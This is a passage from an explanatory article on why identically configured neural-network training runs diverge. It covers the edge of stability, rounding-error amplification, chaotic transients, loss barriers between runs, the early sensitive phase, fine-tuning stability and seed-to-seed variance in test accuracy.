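The factor 1 − ηλ also determines whether a run can settle at a minimum, because near the minimum each step multiplies the remaining distance by this factor. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an isolated minimum is stable for gradient descent if the learning rate times the sharpness there is below 2, and unstable if it is above 2. On a perfectly bowl-shaped loss, a product of 2.1 would move the weights 10% farther from the minimum at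 every step.

Neural networks often exceed this limit without the loss diverging. Sun and colleagues describe 2021 experiments in which Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent and tracked the sharpness. The sharpness rose past 2/η and then oscillated slightly above it, while the loss fell over the long run, though not at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1, for example, the sharpness would hover around 20. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

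The weights stay bounded because the curvature of a network's loss changes from place to place. Consider a valley whose loss is ½s(y)x², where x is the position across the valley, y is the position along it, and s(y) is the sharpness at y. The slope along the valley is ½s′(y)x², where s′ is the rate at which the sharpness changes with y. Gradient descent moves against this slope, toward places where the valley is wider, and moves faster when the swings across the valley are larger. If the sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the swings grow until they push the weights to a wider part of the valley, where the sharpness is below 2/η and the swings die down. Then the sharpness can rise again. Sun and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis that derives this feedback, called self-stabilization, from a third-order approximation of the loss.

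For two nearly identical runs, this means the factor stays close to −1 in the sharpest direction. A gap between the runs in that direction shrinks slowly at best, and it grows whenever the sharpness exceeds the limit.

### Rounding errors at every step

Sun and colleagues tested whether overshooting amplifies rounding errors in a realistic network. In their modified update, described earlier, multiplying and dividing by an odd number k disturbs only the last bit of each step. (A power of two would change nothing, because multiplying a binary number by 2 alters only its exponent.) They trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with six values of k (1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11) and six seeds for the order of the data, using the same starting weights for all 36 runs.

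Test accuracy ranged from 92.99% to 93.87%. Both extremes came from the same seed, with k = 11 and k = 9, so changes in the last bit alone changed accuracy by 0.88 points. On average, changing k gave a spread of 0.16 points, and changing the seed gave 0.17. The choice of batch disturbs the gradient about 200 million times as much as rounding does, but it made almost no difference to the spread.

Sun and colleagues first suspected the network's activation function, which turns each neuron's weighted sum into its output. The network used ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a rounding error there could switch a neuron's contribution to the gradient on or off. But when they replaced ReLU with Swish, a smooth alternative, the spread from rounding was 0.15 points, about the same as before. They also found the effect with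 another network, another dataset and the Adam optimizer.

Next they trained the ResNet-56 at several fixed learning rates, with more steps at lower rates so that the rate times the number of steps stayed the same. For each rate, they measured the distance between a normal run and one with k = 3. The distance grew above a certain rate, but below it the rounding errors shrank during training, even though the network was still learning. This suggests that overshooting is the main cause in this network, because growth on a ridge would continue at a lower rate. But the comparison covers only the initial part of training, so it can't rule out ridges later in training.

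Summers and Dinneen's results don't contradict this, because the lowest maximum learning rate they tried was 0.10, and the ResNet-56 runs diverged at that rate. The rate that removes divergence may be too low to be practical, since very low rates slow training.

### Restrained instabilities

Sun and colleagues explain their results with a theory from the numerical study of physical equations. A computer solves an equation such as the one for heat flow in small time steps. If the steps are too large, rounding errors grow until the solution is useless. The stability test for the heat equation works like the gap rule above. Each step multiplies each error pattern by a fixed factor, and the test requires that no pattern grow.

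In some nonlinear equations, the largest step a solver can safely take depends on the solution itself. Sun and colleagues use one from image denoising, in which smooth regions require very small steps. If the step is too large, errors make a smooth region rough, which raises the safe step size and stops the errors from growing. The equation then smooths the region again, and the cycle repeats. They call this a restrained instability. Steps 10 or 100 times too large leave persistent background noise, but the solution is still recognizable. Steps 1,000 times too large make the errors grow without limit.

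They argue that a neuron's activation function plays the same role in training. Near zero, where the function bends, a layer can tolerate only a limited learning rate. If the rate is too high, the weights grow quickly and move into a region where the function is nearly straight and the same learning rate may be safe. The training data can then push them back. Small errors grow each time the weights pass through the region where the function bends.

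Sun and colleagues tested this on a one-layer network trained on a single checkerboard image. At learning rates below 0.03, the loss converged smoothly and rounding errors did not grow. Between 0.03 and 0.1, the loss oscillated, and the gap between a normal run and one with k = 3 grew quickly before leveling off. Above 0.1, the loss diverged. The learning rate times the sharpness stayed below 2 at rates of 0.01 and 0.03, but sometimes rose above 2 at 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09. In this small network, rounding errors grew at the same learning rates that put it at the edge of stability.

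Extending the theory to a ResNet-56 relies on an analogy. The gap between two ResNet-56 runs also grows quickly and then levels off, and there is also a threshold learning rate. Sun and colleagues give an approximate argument that each layer of a deeper network obeys the same kind of stability condition. In experiments on handwritten 0s and 1s, the highest stable learning rate was between 90 and 100 for a one-layer network and between 10 and 20 for a two-layer one. Instability seems to have more places to start in a network with more layers.

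### What chaos requires

Chaos is a stricter idea than sensitivity to small changes. The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearby trajectories separate:

Λ = (1/t) × ln(gap after t steps ÷ starting gap)

If the gap grows by 10% every step, Λ is ln 1.1, or about 0.095. A negative exponent means the gap shrinks. Strictly, the exponent is a limit for an infinitely small starting gap and infinitely many steps. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way for SGD near a point where the average gradient is zero.

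They also derive the exponent for the simplest case, in which the weights move in only one direction and the noise from the random batches vanishes at that point. The exponent is the average of ln|1 − ηλ| over the batches, where λ is the curvature of the loss on each batch. Suppose half the batches have ηλ = 0.5 and half have ηλ = 2.8. The first kind multiplies the size of the gap by 0.5 and the second by 1.8. These factors average 1.15, but one batch of each kind multiplies the gap by 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, so the exponent is about −0.05 and the gap shrinks. Training can therefore amplify a difference at many steps and still erase it eventually.

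A chaotic process has a positive exponent, and its trajectory also stays within a bounded region and never settles at a point or into a repeating cycle. If a weight doubles at every step, any gap doubles too, but the process isn't chaotic because the weight grows without bound.

Gradient descent can be chaotic in this full sense. For the earlier loss with two valleys, raising the learning rate to 2 makes the update w → 3w − 2w³. Writing w as √2 cos θ turns this into θ → 3θ + π. Each step triples any small gap in θ, so the exponent is ln 3, or about 1.1. Starting points of 0.5 and 0.501 become −0.461 and −0.488 after three steps, a gap 27 times as large. The weight stays between −√2 and √2, but a typical run never settles. Jiménez-González and colleagues computed the behavior across a range of learning rates and found that the weight settles in one of the valleys at low rates. As the rate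 rises, the weight cycles between two values, then among four, and so on until its motion becomes chaotic.

### Small networks at large learning rates

Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, looked for chaos in the training of a network with 83 weights. The network classified iris flowers into three species from four measurements. Training was deterministic because every step used all 120 training flowers and the same learning rate. The researchers shifted each starting weight by at most 10⁻⁸ and tracked the distance between the altered and original runs.

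At a learning rate of 0.01, the gap between runs grew slowly and irregularly, not exponentially. At 1, the network still learned well, though its loss sometimes rose between steps. In most cases, the gap grew exponentially early in training and then leveled off. The average exponent was about 0.33, so the gap doubled about every two steps. At 5, the loss alternated between nearly periodic stretches and irregular ones that looked chaotic, but the network classified flowers essentially at random.

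The figure of 0.33 comes from 500 sets of starting weights, but the researchers dropped about 10% of the cases because the growth did not fit an exponential curve well or was too slow. The average therefore describes the runs that diverged exponentially.

Jiménez-González and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the iris study, trained a larger network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, again with all the data at every step and a constant learning rate. At a rate of 10, the gap grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then leveled off. The average exponent across 50 sets of starting weights was about 0.68, so the gap nearly doubled at each step. Exponential growth set in at rates between 1 and 10. The network reached 90% test accuracy fastest at a rate of about 7.5, which is roughly where almost every set of starting weights showed exponential growth. The sharpness in these runs approached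 2/η. At a rate of 20, the network did not learn usefully.

Tiny differences can probably grow exponentially even without overshooting. In a preliminary test on a digit classifier, Danovski and colleagues found exponential growth even at a learning rate of 1, where the loss fell steadily. Negative curvature would explain this, though they did not test for it.

Both studies give evidence of sensitive dependence for a limited time at the start of training. Jiménez-González and colleagues call this a chaotic transient. They leave open whether it also occurs with small random batches or a changing learning rate, which are standard in practice.

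### A standard training schedule

Kwok and colleagues measured the gap between runs under more typical conditions. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with small batches and a learning rate that rose during the first 2% of training and then fell steadily. Both runs used the same randomness and differed only in a perturbation to one run's weights. The distance between the two sets of weights grew throughout training, but not at the exponential rate the linear rule would suggest. Gaps that started at very different sizes followed nearly the same curve.

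These results are compatible with a short burst of exponential growth. In a linear system, a starting gap 1,000 times as large would remain 1,000 times as large. The nearly identical curves suggest that every gap quickly grew too large for the linear rule to apply. A perturbation of 0.01% that grew by 10% per step would be 10,000 times as large after 97 steps. That is only 0.4% of a 25,000-step run, so the burst would be hard to see on a graph of the whole run. But Kwok and colleagues do not identify such a burst, and they say more work is needed to explain the growth they observed.

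The strict definition of chaos doesn't fit an ordinary training run. A run has a fixed number of steps, so it has no infinite-time exponent, and a finite-time estimate depends on how many steps it covers. An exponent of 0.68 over 30 steps means the logarithm of the gap grows by about 20. If the gap then stays the same size, the average exponent is 0.02 over 1,000 steps and less than 0.001 over 25,000. In theory, making the starting gap smaller and smaller avoids this problem because the growth never levels off, but in 32-bit arithmetic a gap can't be smaller than one bit.

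The falling learning rate also weakens the amplification. In a direction with a curvature of 21, a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the gap by −1.1 at each step, so the gap grows, while a rate of 0.05 multiplies it by −0.05, shrinking it twentyfold. In real training, however, sharpness isn't constant. The stability limit 2/η rises as the learning rate η falls, so sharpness can also rise without making training unstable.

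"Chaotic" is therefore a reasonable description of the early part of some training runs, when tiny differences grow exponentially, but it is misleading for a whole run that ends near a minimum. A lasting difference also doesn't require chaos, as in the example of the two runs on either side of the hump. Once two runs are far apart, lowering the learning rate helps each one settle where it has ended up, but doesn't bring them back together.

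## How long does the sensitivity last, and do separated runs reach different solutions?

In the one-weight example with a hump at 0, two runs have clearly reached different solutions when one ends near −1 and the other near 1. In a real network, the weights alone don't show this, because two networks that are far apart can be on the same wide valley floor or have a ridge between them. Researchers distinguish the two cases by measuring the loss at points between the networks.

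### The loss barrier

Call the two networks' lists of weights θ and θ′. Blending them means multiplying every weight in θ by some fraction α, multiplying the matching weight in θ′ by 1 − α, and adding the two. At α = 0.5 the blend is the plain average. A blend is itself a network of the same design, so its loss is easy to compute without any further training. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss of a blend exceeds the straight line joining the two networks' own losses:

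barrier = maximum over α of [ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)]

Take the loss w⁴/4 − w²/2 again, and suppose one run ended at 1 and the other at −1. Both have a loss of −0.25. (The negative sign is harmless, since only differences in loss matter.)

| α | Blended weight | Loss of the blend | Straight line | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.11 | −0.25 | 0.14 |
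| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.11 | −0.25 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.25, the height of the hump. If the runs had ended at 0.9 and 1.1, every blend would lie below the straight line, so the barrier would be 0. A basin is a region of weights with no barrier between any two of its points.

For real networks, Kwok and colleagues compute the training loss at 11 evenly spaced values of α. They point out that a barrier does not mean two networks sit in isolated valleys. It rules out only the straight path between them. With a single weight there is no other path, but with millions of weights, earlier experiments usually found a curved path of low loss between two trained networks. The straight path still matters in practice because engineers sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights, which works only if there is no barrier along that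 path.

### Reordered neurons

A barrier can also appear between two networks that compute exactly the same function. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons, and outputs ReLU(b₁x) + ReLU(b₂x). Network A has b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1, and network B is A with its neurons swapped, so b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 1. Both output |x|. Averaging their weights gives b₁ = b₂ = 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. If the target is |x| and the training inputs are 1 and −1, A and B have a squared error of 0 on each input, and the averaged network has a squared error of 1 on each.

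Swapping B's neurons back removes the barrier. Researchers call the arbitrary order of neurons permutation symmetry. A large network has too many orderings to try them all, so researchers use a matching algorithm to search for the ordering of one network's neurons that brings its weights close to the other's. If the barrier vanishes when they measure it again, the two runs learned the same function in a different arrangement. Otherwise, either the runs learned different functions or the search missed the right ordering.

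### Splitting one run into two

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made the first careful measurements of when runs separate, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network for k steps, copied it, and trained the two copies to the end with different data orders and augmentation. They then looked for a barrier between the copies, measuring test error instead of loss, and counted any rise below 2 percentage points as no barrier.

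When the copies split at the very start, the blends halfway between them did no better than random guessing. The one exception was a small digit classifier, whose error rose by less than a point. With later splits the barrier shrank and then disappeared. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 this happened at step 2,000 of 63,000, and for VGG-16, another image classifier, at step 1,000. Two larger networks on ImageNet took longer, 20% of training for a ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3. (The ImageNet results were somewhat worse on the training images, where Inception-v3 never lost its barrier at any split time in the experiment.)

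Copies that split later also have less time to move apart, which could produce the same pattern without any change in the network. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after the split, with the learning rate schedule restarted. The barriers were indistinguishable from those without the extra training.

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found that the sensitive phase for a ResNet-20 ended two to three epochs into a 200-epoch run. To find out what changes at that point, they tracked the network's tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one image would alter the network's output on another. The kernel changed quickly during the first few epochs, then slowed to a low, steady rate around when the barrier vanished.

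The kernel matters because a network whose kernel stayed fixed would train like a linear model. Its loss would be convex, and two copies could not end up in different basins. Fort and colleagues tested how close real networks come to this by training a network normally, then replacing it with its linear approximation and continuing to train. Approximations taken at the start did badly. Those taken after three or four epochs had less than a third of that error, but approximations did not match the full network until they were taken after 30 to 90 epochs. So when the barrier disappears, the network is much closer to linear than it was at the start, though still not linear.

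### One perturbation, then identical training

In both of these experiments the copies received different noise at every step after the split. That shows when ordinary randomness stops sending runs into different basins. It can't show how small a disturbance is enough, or at which step the damage occurs. Kwok and colleagues, whose paper the 2025 conference proceedings list under Altıntaş's name first, isolated a single disturbance with this procedure:

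1. Choose starting weights, either random or pretrained.
2. Train deterministically, with every seed fixed, until step t.
3. Copy the network and add a small perturbation to one copy.
4. Train both copies to the end on the same batches, in the same order, with the same augmentation.
5. Compare the two finished networks.

Without a perturbation, the two copies finished exactly identical, so any difference at the end comes from step 3.

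Perturbation sizes are relative to the network's random starting weights, so a 1% perturbation is about 1% as large as those weights taken together. Kwok and colleagues used batch perturbations, which follow the gradient on one extra batch, as if one copy had taken an additional training step. They also used Gaussian perturbations, which add random numbers drawn in the same way as the starting weights, so their direction is random.

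In the 25,000-step ResNet-20 runs described earlier, Kwok and colleagues found that a batch perturbation of 0.01% at the start led to a large barrier at the end. They then tried even smaller disturbances by changing only a fraction of the weights. Changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier, even though a change that small is well below hardware noise.

The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when they came 0.5% of the way through training. At that point, step 125, the network has seen only about a third of the training images. Stability kept improving after that, and halfway through training only perturbations of 10% left any barrier.

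The direction of a perturbation mattered less at initialization than later in training. Batch perturbations produced higher barriers than Gaussian ones of the same size, but at initialization both produced high barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the early instability comes mainly from the state of the network rather than the kind of disturbance. Because direction matters later in training, results from that stage with ordinary training noise may not carry over to other disturbances.

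### What removes the barrier and what doesn't

Reordering the networks with the matching algorithm did not lower the barriers, even though the two networks had started from the same weights. The same algorithm does lower barriers, at least in part, between networks trained from different starting weights. A better search might find an ordering that this one missed, though Kwok and colleagues think that unlikely.

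They also compared the networks without using the barrier, by checking whether the last block of each network represented the same pairs of images as similar, using 1,000 images. The measure, angular CKA, runs from 0 for matching representations to 90 degrees for unrelated ones, and does not depend on the order of the neurons. Representations differed more after earlier and larger perturbations and in pairs with higher barriers, so the separated ResNets appear to represent images differently. In most of the ResNet settings, averaging the predictions of an original and a perturbed network also helped more when their representations differed more, as one would expect if they make different mistakes. The pattern did not hold for vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

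A longer warm-up (20% of training instead of 2%) and a shallower, wider network (a ResNet-8 with a similar number of weights) each made the ResNets more stable. Combining them helped more than either alone, but a perturbation at initialization still led to a barrier. Training was less stable with Adam than with SGD. The paper is inconsistent about batch size and weight decay (a rule that steadily shrinks the weights). According to the main text, larger batches increase stability and weight decay reduces it, but the appendix reports the reverse for both, so neither effect is a safe basis for a training recipe.

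These results leave open whether ridges or overshooting determines which basin a run reaches. The barriers fell sharply by step 125, while the learning rate was still rising toward its peak at step 500. If overshooting at the peak rate sent runs into different basins, a perturbation at step 125 should have been nearly as harmful as one at step 0, because both copies still had the largest steps ahead of them. That favors a ridge near the starting point. But the benefit of a longer warm-up favors overshooting, because smaller early steps would not help much against a ridge, so both may contribute.

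### When the sensitive phase ends

*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment that compared the two networks at many points in training instead of only at the end. The experiment trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. For VGG-16, a barrier appeared only if the perturbation came before about step 2,500, and only once training had passed that step. Disagreement between the networks followed the same pattern. The path of the weights also changed direction at that step, and Zhou and colleagues conjecture that this inflection point marks the end of the chaotic phase. In ResNet-20, the inflection point came between steps 100 and 500, about when the tangent kernel stabilized.

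| Experiment | Network | Disturbance | When the barrier goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | New noise at every step | Step 2,000 (3% of training) |
| Frankle and colleagues | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | New noise at every step | Step 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Frankle and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | New noise at every step | Epoch 18 (20%) |
| Fort and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | New noise at every step | Epochs 2–3 (1–1.5%) |
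| Kwok and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | One perturbation | Much lower by step 125 (0.5%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | One perturbation | Steps 100–500 |
| Zhou and colleagues | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | One perturbation | About step 2,500 |

For ResNet-20, the sensitive phase is shorter for a single perturbation than for continuous noise. This is expected, because a run that receives new noise at every step gets the first disturbance and all the later ones. Kwok and colleagues confirmed this directly by scaling a batch perturbation to the size of one step's ordinary noise and finding that it produced lower barriers than the splitting experiment of Frankle and colleagues.

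VGG-16 doesn't fit the pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that a single tiny perturbation mattered until step 2,500, but Frankle and colleagues found that constant noise stopped mattering at step 1,000. The first study looked for a rise in test loss and the second for a rise of at least 2 points in test error, and loss can rise a good deal before the network's top answers change. The exact end of the sensitive phase depends on the measure, and the seven rows above are consistent only in placing it early.

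Training after that point still matters. Zhou and colleagues measured how far the kernel moved from its value at a chosen reference step, and found that the distance rose and then leveled off. They picture the kernel as moving inside a narrow cone. Switching to linear training still gave lower accuracy than continuing normally, though the gap was smaller the later the switch came. They tested two image classifiers and offer no theory. *Model Merging* (2026) restates the commonly accepted view that a run settles early into one linearly connected region, which also explains why copies of a network that split late enough are good candidates for averaging.

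### Fine-tuning from pretrained weights

If the sensitive phase comes at the start of training, a pretrained network should be past it. This is largely true for image classifiers. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a 100-class photograph dataset, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning from a checkpoint 0.24% of the way through pretraining gave barriers similar to those of ordinary training. Fine-tuning from late checkpoints gave no barriers, even with perturbations of up to 1%. Pretraining on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 was slightly less stable.

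The weights of these networks separated even when there was no barrier between them. In fine-tuning from a late checkpoint, two copies ended 39.4 apart when one was perturbed by 0.001% at the start, and 40.4 apart when it was perturbed by 1%. The final distance was almost the same even though the second perturbation was a thousand times as large, and the barrier was 0.00 in both cases. So two runs can end up about as far apart as training will take them and still be in the same basin.

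More pretraining did not always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues used MultiBERT, a set of repeated trainings of the language model BERT with published intermediate checkpoints. They fine-tuned the checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps on several classification tasks. On two of them, deciding whether a passage contains the answer to a question and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the final checkpoint led to the largest barriers. It also gave the highest accuracy after fine-tuning, 91% on the first task against 84% from the earliest checkpoint.

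They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on grade-school math problems. They started from checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and later checkpoints again led to higher barriers. Among vision transformers of the same size, one with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as one without it.

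Kwok and colleagues speculate that a heavily pretrained model has overfitted its pretraining text and become brittle. As support, they note that on some tasks the last MultiBERT checkpoint was less accurate before fine-tuning than the earlier ones. That evidence is weak, because accuracy on the question-answering task was 44%, 52% and 54%, and guessing on its yes-or-no questions would give about 50%.

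The instability matters because developers build assistants by fine-tuning from the end of a very long pretraining run. In these experiments, such late checkpoints had the highest barriers, though the models were tiny by current standards. Kwok and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Juneja and colleagues, in which ordinary training noise alone was enough to send fine-tuned language models into different basins. In the fine-tuned BERT models, the distance between two networks' weights had little or no relation to the barrier between them.

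### Randomness that starts at epoch 50

Summers and Dinneen reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the beginning of training is not particularly sensitive. They trained 100 ResNet-14s identically for a number of epochs, and only then let the data order or another source of randomness vary between them. When the networks shared the first 50 of 500 epochs, their final accuracy varied almost as much as when the randomness started at epoch 0. The variation shrank only gradually as the randomness started later. If the first few epochs settled the outcome, networks that shared 50 epochs should have finished nearly alike.

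Part of the explanation is that each network kept training on its own random batches for another 450 epochs, or about 45,000 steps, after epoch 50. A single perturbation at epoch 50 would probably have done far less, since late perturbations had little effect in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues. Summers and Dinneen changed single bits only at the start of training, so they did not test this case.

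Accuracy spread and loss barriers also measure different things. Two of these ResNet-14s typically disagree on about 1,060 of the 10,000 test photographs. Suppose exactly one network is right on 900 of those, and which one is right is as random as a coin toss. The difference between their scores would then have a standard deviation of about √900, or 30 photographs, across pairs. That is 0.30 percentage points for the difference and 0.21 for each network alone, close to the measured spread of 0.21 to 0.26. Disagreement on individual images can therefore produce a spread of this size regardless of which basin the networks are in.

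Networks in the same basin can disagree. In the two-weight model described earlier, every blend of the trained pairs (0.85, 0.15) and (0.35, 0.65) also has weights that sum to 1, so the barrier between them is zero. Yet the two models gave very different answers when the two measurements differed.

Frankle and colleagues have the most direct evidence from real networks, because they measured barriers and disagreement in the same splitting experiment. As the split moved later, the barrier between full-sized networks vanished, but the number of images that the two copies classified differently stayed roughly the same, or in some settings fell gradually for the latest splits. They saw no relationship between the two measures. Summers and Dinneen, who did find an early sensitive phase, got a very similar result.

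Fort and colleagues got a somewhat different result for ResNet-20. Copies that split after the early phase disagreed less than copies that split before it, though the differences within a basin were not negligible. Neither group explains the discrepancy.

Pruned networks also behaved more alike once they shared a basin. Frankle and colleagues removed most of a ResNet-20's weights, reset the rest to earlier values, and trained two copies with different noise. When the weights were reset to their starting values, the copies ended with a barrier between them and disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images, half the maximum their error rates allowed. When the weights were reset to their values at step 1,000, there was no barrier and the copies disagreed on about 350 images, or 21% of the maximum. Accuracy also rose, from about 89% to 91.5%.

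Summers and Dinneen did not measure barriers, so it can only be inferred that their late-splitting ResNet-14s shared a basin. This is plausible because epoch 50 is 10% of the way through their training, and comparable networks on CIFAR-10 had lost their barriers by 3%.

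## How alike do the finished networks behave?

Two networks trained with the same recipe can end up in the same loss basin and still disagree on many test photographs. Their scores usually differ a little, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the higher-scoring network is better or just did well on those particular photographs.

### Better networks or luckier ones

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, first posted in April 2023 and later revised, Keller Jordan trained small ResNets, which are standard image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 different seeds. After 64 epochs, their test accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst networks were 1.4 points apart.

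Jordan then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 photographs. If some seeds produced better networks, a run that did well on one half should also do well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Training many times and keeping the highest-scoring network therefore mostly selects for luck.

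The same pattern holds for individual photographs. Of the runs, 36.2% classified one test photograph correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these outcomes were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among nearly 50 million pairs of photographs, only five differed from the rate expected under independence by more than two percentage points.

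This is consistent with the earlier finding that networks tend to fail on the same photographs, because some photographs are hard for every run. Independence here means that, given how hard each photograph is, knowing that a run got one wrong doesn't help predict how it will do on another.

Independence makes it possible to separate luck from quality. A photograph that a network gets wrong with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of errors. Adding this up over the test set and converting to accuracy predicts a spread of 0.145 points from luck alone, and the observed spread was 0.149. Because variances add, the part that luck does not explain is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points. This is the spread in true accuracy (over all photographs of the same kind) given earlier.

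### From disagreement to spread

The coin model also gives a general formula for the earlier estimate of how much spread in accuracy a given disagreement can produce. For one photograph, the chance that exactly one of two runs is wrong is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the photograph's contribution to the variance. Whenever exactly one run is wrong, the two disagree. So if two runs disagree on a share d of n photographs, the variance of the number of errors is at most dn/2, and dividing by n² gives

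accuracy spread ≤ √(d / 2n)

For ResNet-14, d is 0.107 and n is 10,000, so the limit is 0.0023, or 0.23 percentage points. The average spread over Summers and Dinneen's seven settings was also 0.23 percentage points.

The formula gives an upper limit because two wrong answers can also disagree. If one run labels a truck a ship and the other labels it a plane, the disagreement rises but the two scores stay equal. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so wrong answers can differ in many ways. The next table applies the formula to Summers and Dinneen's runs in which every source of randomness varied.

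| Task and network | Test images | Disagreement | Limit on spread (points) | Observed spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one fully connected hidden layer | 10,000 | 24.9% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, one convolutional hidden layer | 10,000 | 12.7% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-14 | 10,000 | 10.7% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10,000 | 4.8% | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| MNIST, small network | 10,000 | 0.56% | 0.053 | 0.046 |
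| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 20.7% | 0.14 | 0.10 |

On ImageNet the observed spread is 0.10 points, well below the limit. If the flips there are independent, this spread means that exactly one of two runs is right on about 10% of the images. That is about half of the 20.7% of images on which the two runs disagree. On the other half, both runs would give different wrong answers.

The limit holds only if the errors are independent. If some runs really are better than others, the errors are correlated and the spread can exceed the limit. It does in two rows of the table, by 0.03 points each. But these spreads are uncertain by 0.01 to 0.02 points, and the one-bit runs of the same two networks had spreads below their limits (0.21 against 0.23, and 0.13 against 0.15). The table is therefore at most weak evidence that some runs are better than others.

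### Why the flips are unavoidable

Jordan traces the variation in test scores to a property of training that Jiang and colleagues described in 2021, class-wise calibration. Suppose many runs each sort photographs into cats and dogs. The recipe is calibrated if, among the photographs that 70% of the runs call "cat", 70% really are cats, and likewise for every other percentage. Take 100 photographs from that group:

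1. Seventy are cats and thirty are dogs.
2. A typical run mislabels 30% of the cats, which is 21, and 70% of the dogs, which is also 21. It makes 42 errors.
3. Each photograph, cat or dog, adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the variance of the number of errors. The total is 21, half the number of errors.
4. The same holds for any other percentage. If a share q of the runs says "cat", the error rate is 2q(1 − q) and the variance per photograph is q(1 − q).

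With two classes and independent errors, the variance of test accuracy is the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. To test this, Jordan split CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups in all 511 possible ways and trained networks on each task. The formula predicted the measured variation almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). With more than two classes, the proof gives only a lower limit on the variance, which is the error rate divided by n times the number of classes. For the 64-epoch networks, this limit corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points, half of what Jordan observed.

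Calibration also implies that two runs disagree exactly as often as one run errs, as Jiang and colleagues proved. In the example, two runs give different answers on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the photographs, and each run is wrong on 42%. ResNet-14's runs do disagree about as often as each one errs. The result fits the ImageNet ResNet-18 less well, since its runs disagree only about three quarters as often as each one errs. They share more mistakes than runs of a calibrated recipe would.

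The argument explains why test scores must vary if a calibrated recipe makes any errors. It doesn't explain why training is calibrated or why the networks are so close in quality. The full formula has a second term for real differences in quality, and only the experiments show that this term is small.

### Runs that really differ

BERT-large is the clearest exception to the pattern of similar behavior. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, then estimated how much of the variation between runs was due to chance.

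| Model | Spread on the test set (points) | Estimated spread in true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Luck on the 1,725 test examples contributes about 0.8 points to both rows. The rest of the variation comes from real differences between networks, which account for most of the variation in BERT-large. Two BERT-large runs could differ by more than 15 points in test accuracy. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues recommended running BERT fine-tuning many times and keeping the best result. Jordan's figures support this for BERT-large, because its best runs are better networks. For BERT-base, the top 15% of seeds on a validation set did only 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so following the advice would mostly overfit the validation set.

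Mosbach and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the instability of BERT-large can be reduced by warming up the learning rate, training longer at a lower rate, and correcting a bias in Adam's running averages. That would fit the earlier evidence that large early steps amplify small differences, though Jordan did not test these remedies.

Image classifiers also show real differences when training goes less well. After only 4 epochs on CIFAR-10, the spread in true accuracy was 0.52 points, about 16 times the spread after 64 epochs. Raising the learning rate from its best value of 0.5 to 1.0 increased the spread in test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan estimates that it multiplied the variance in true accuracy by five. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that doesn't cause this extra variance. Real differences also appear on off-distribution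 inputs, which a later section covers.

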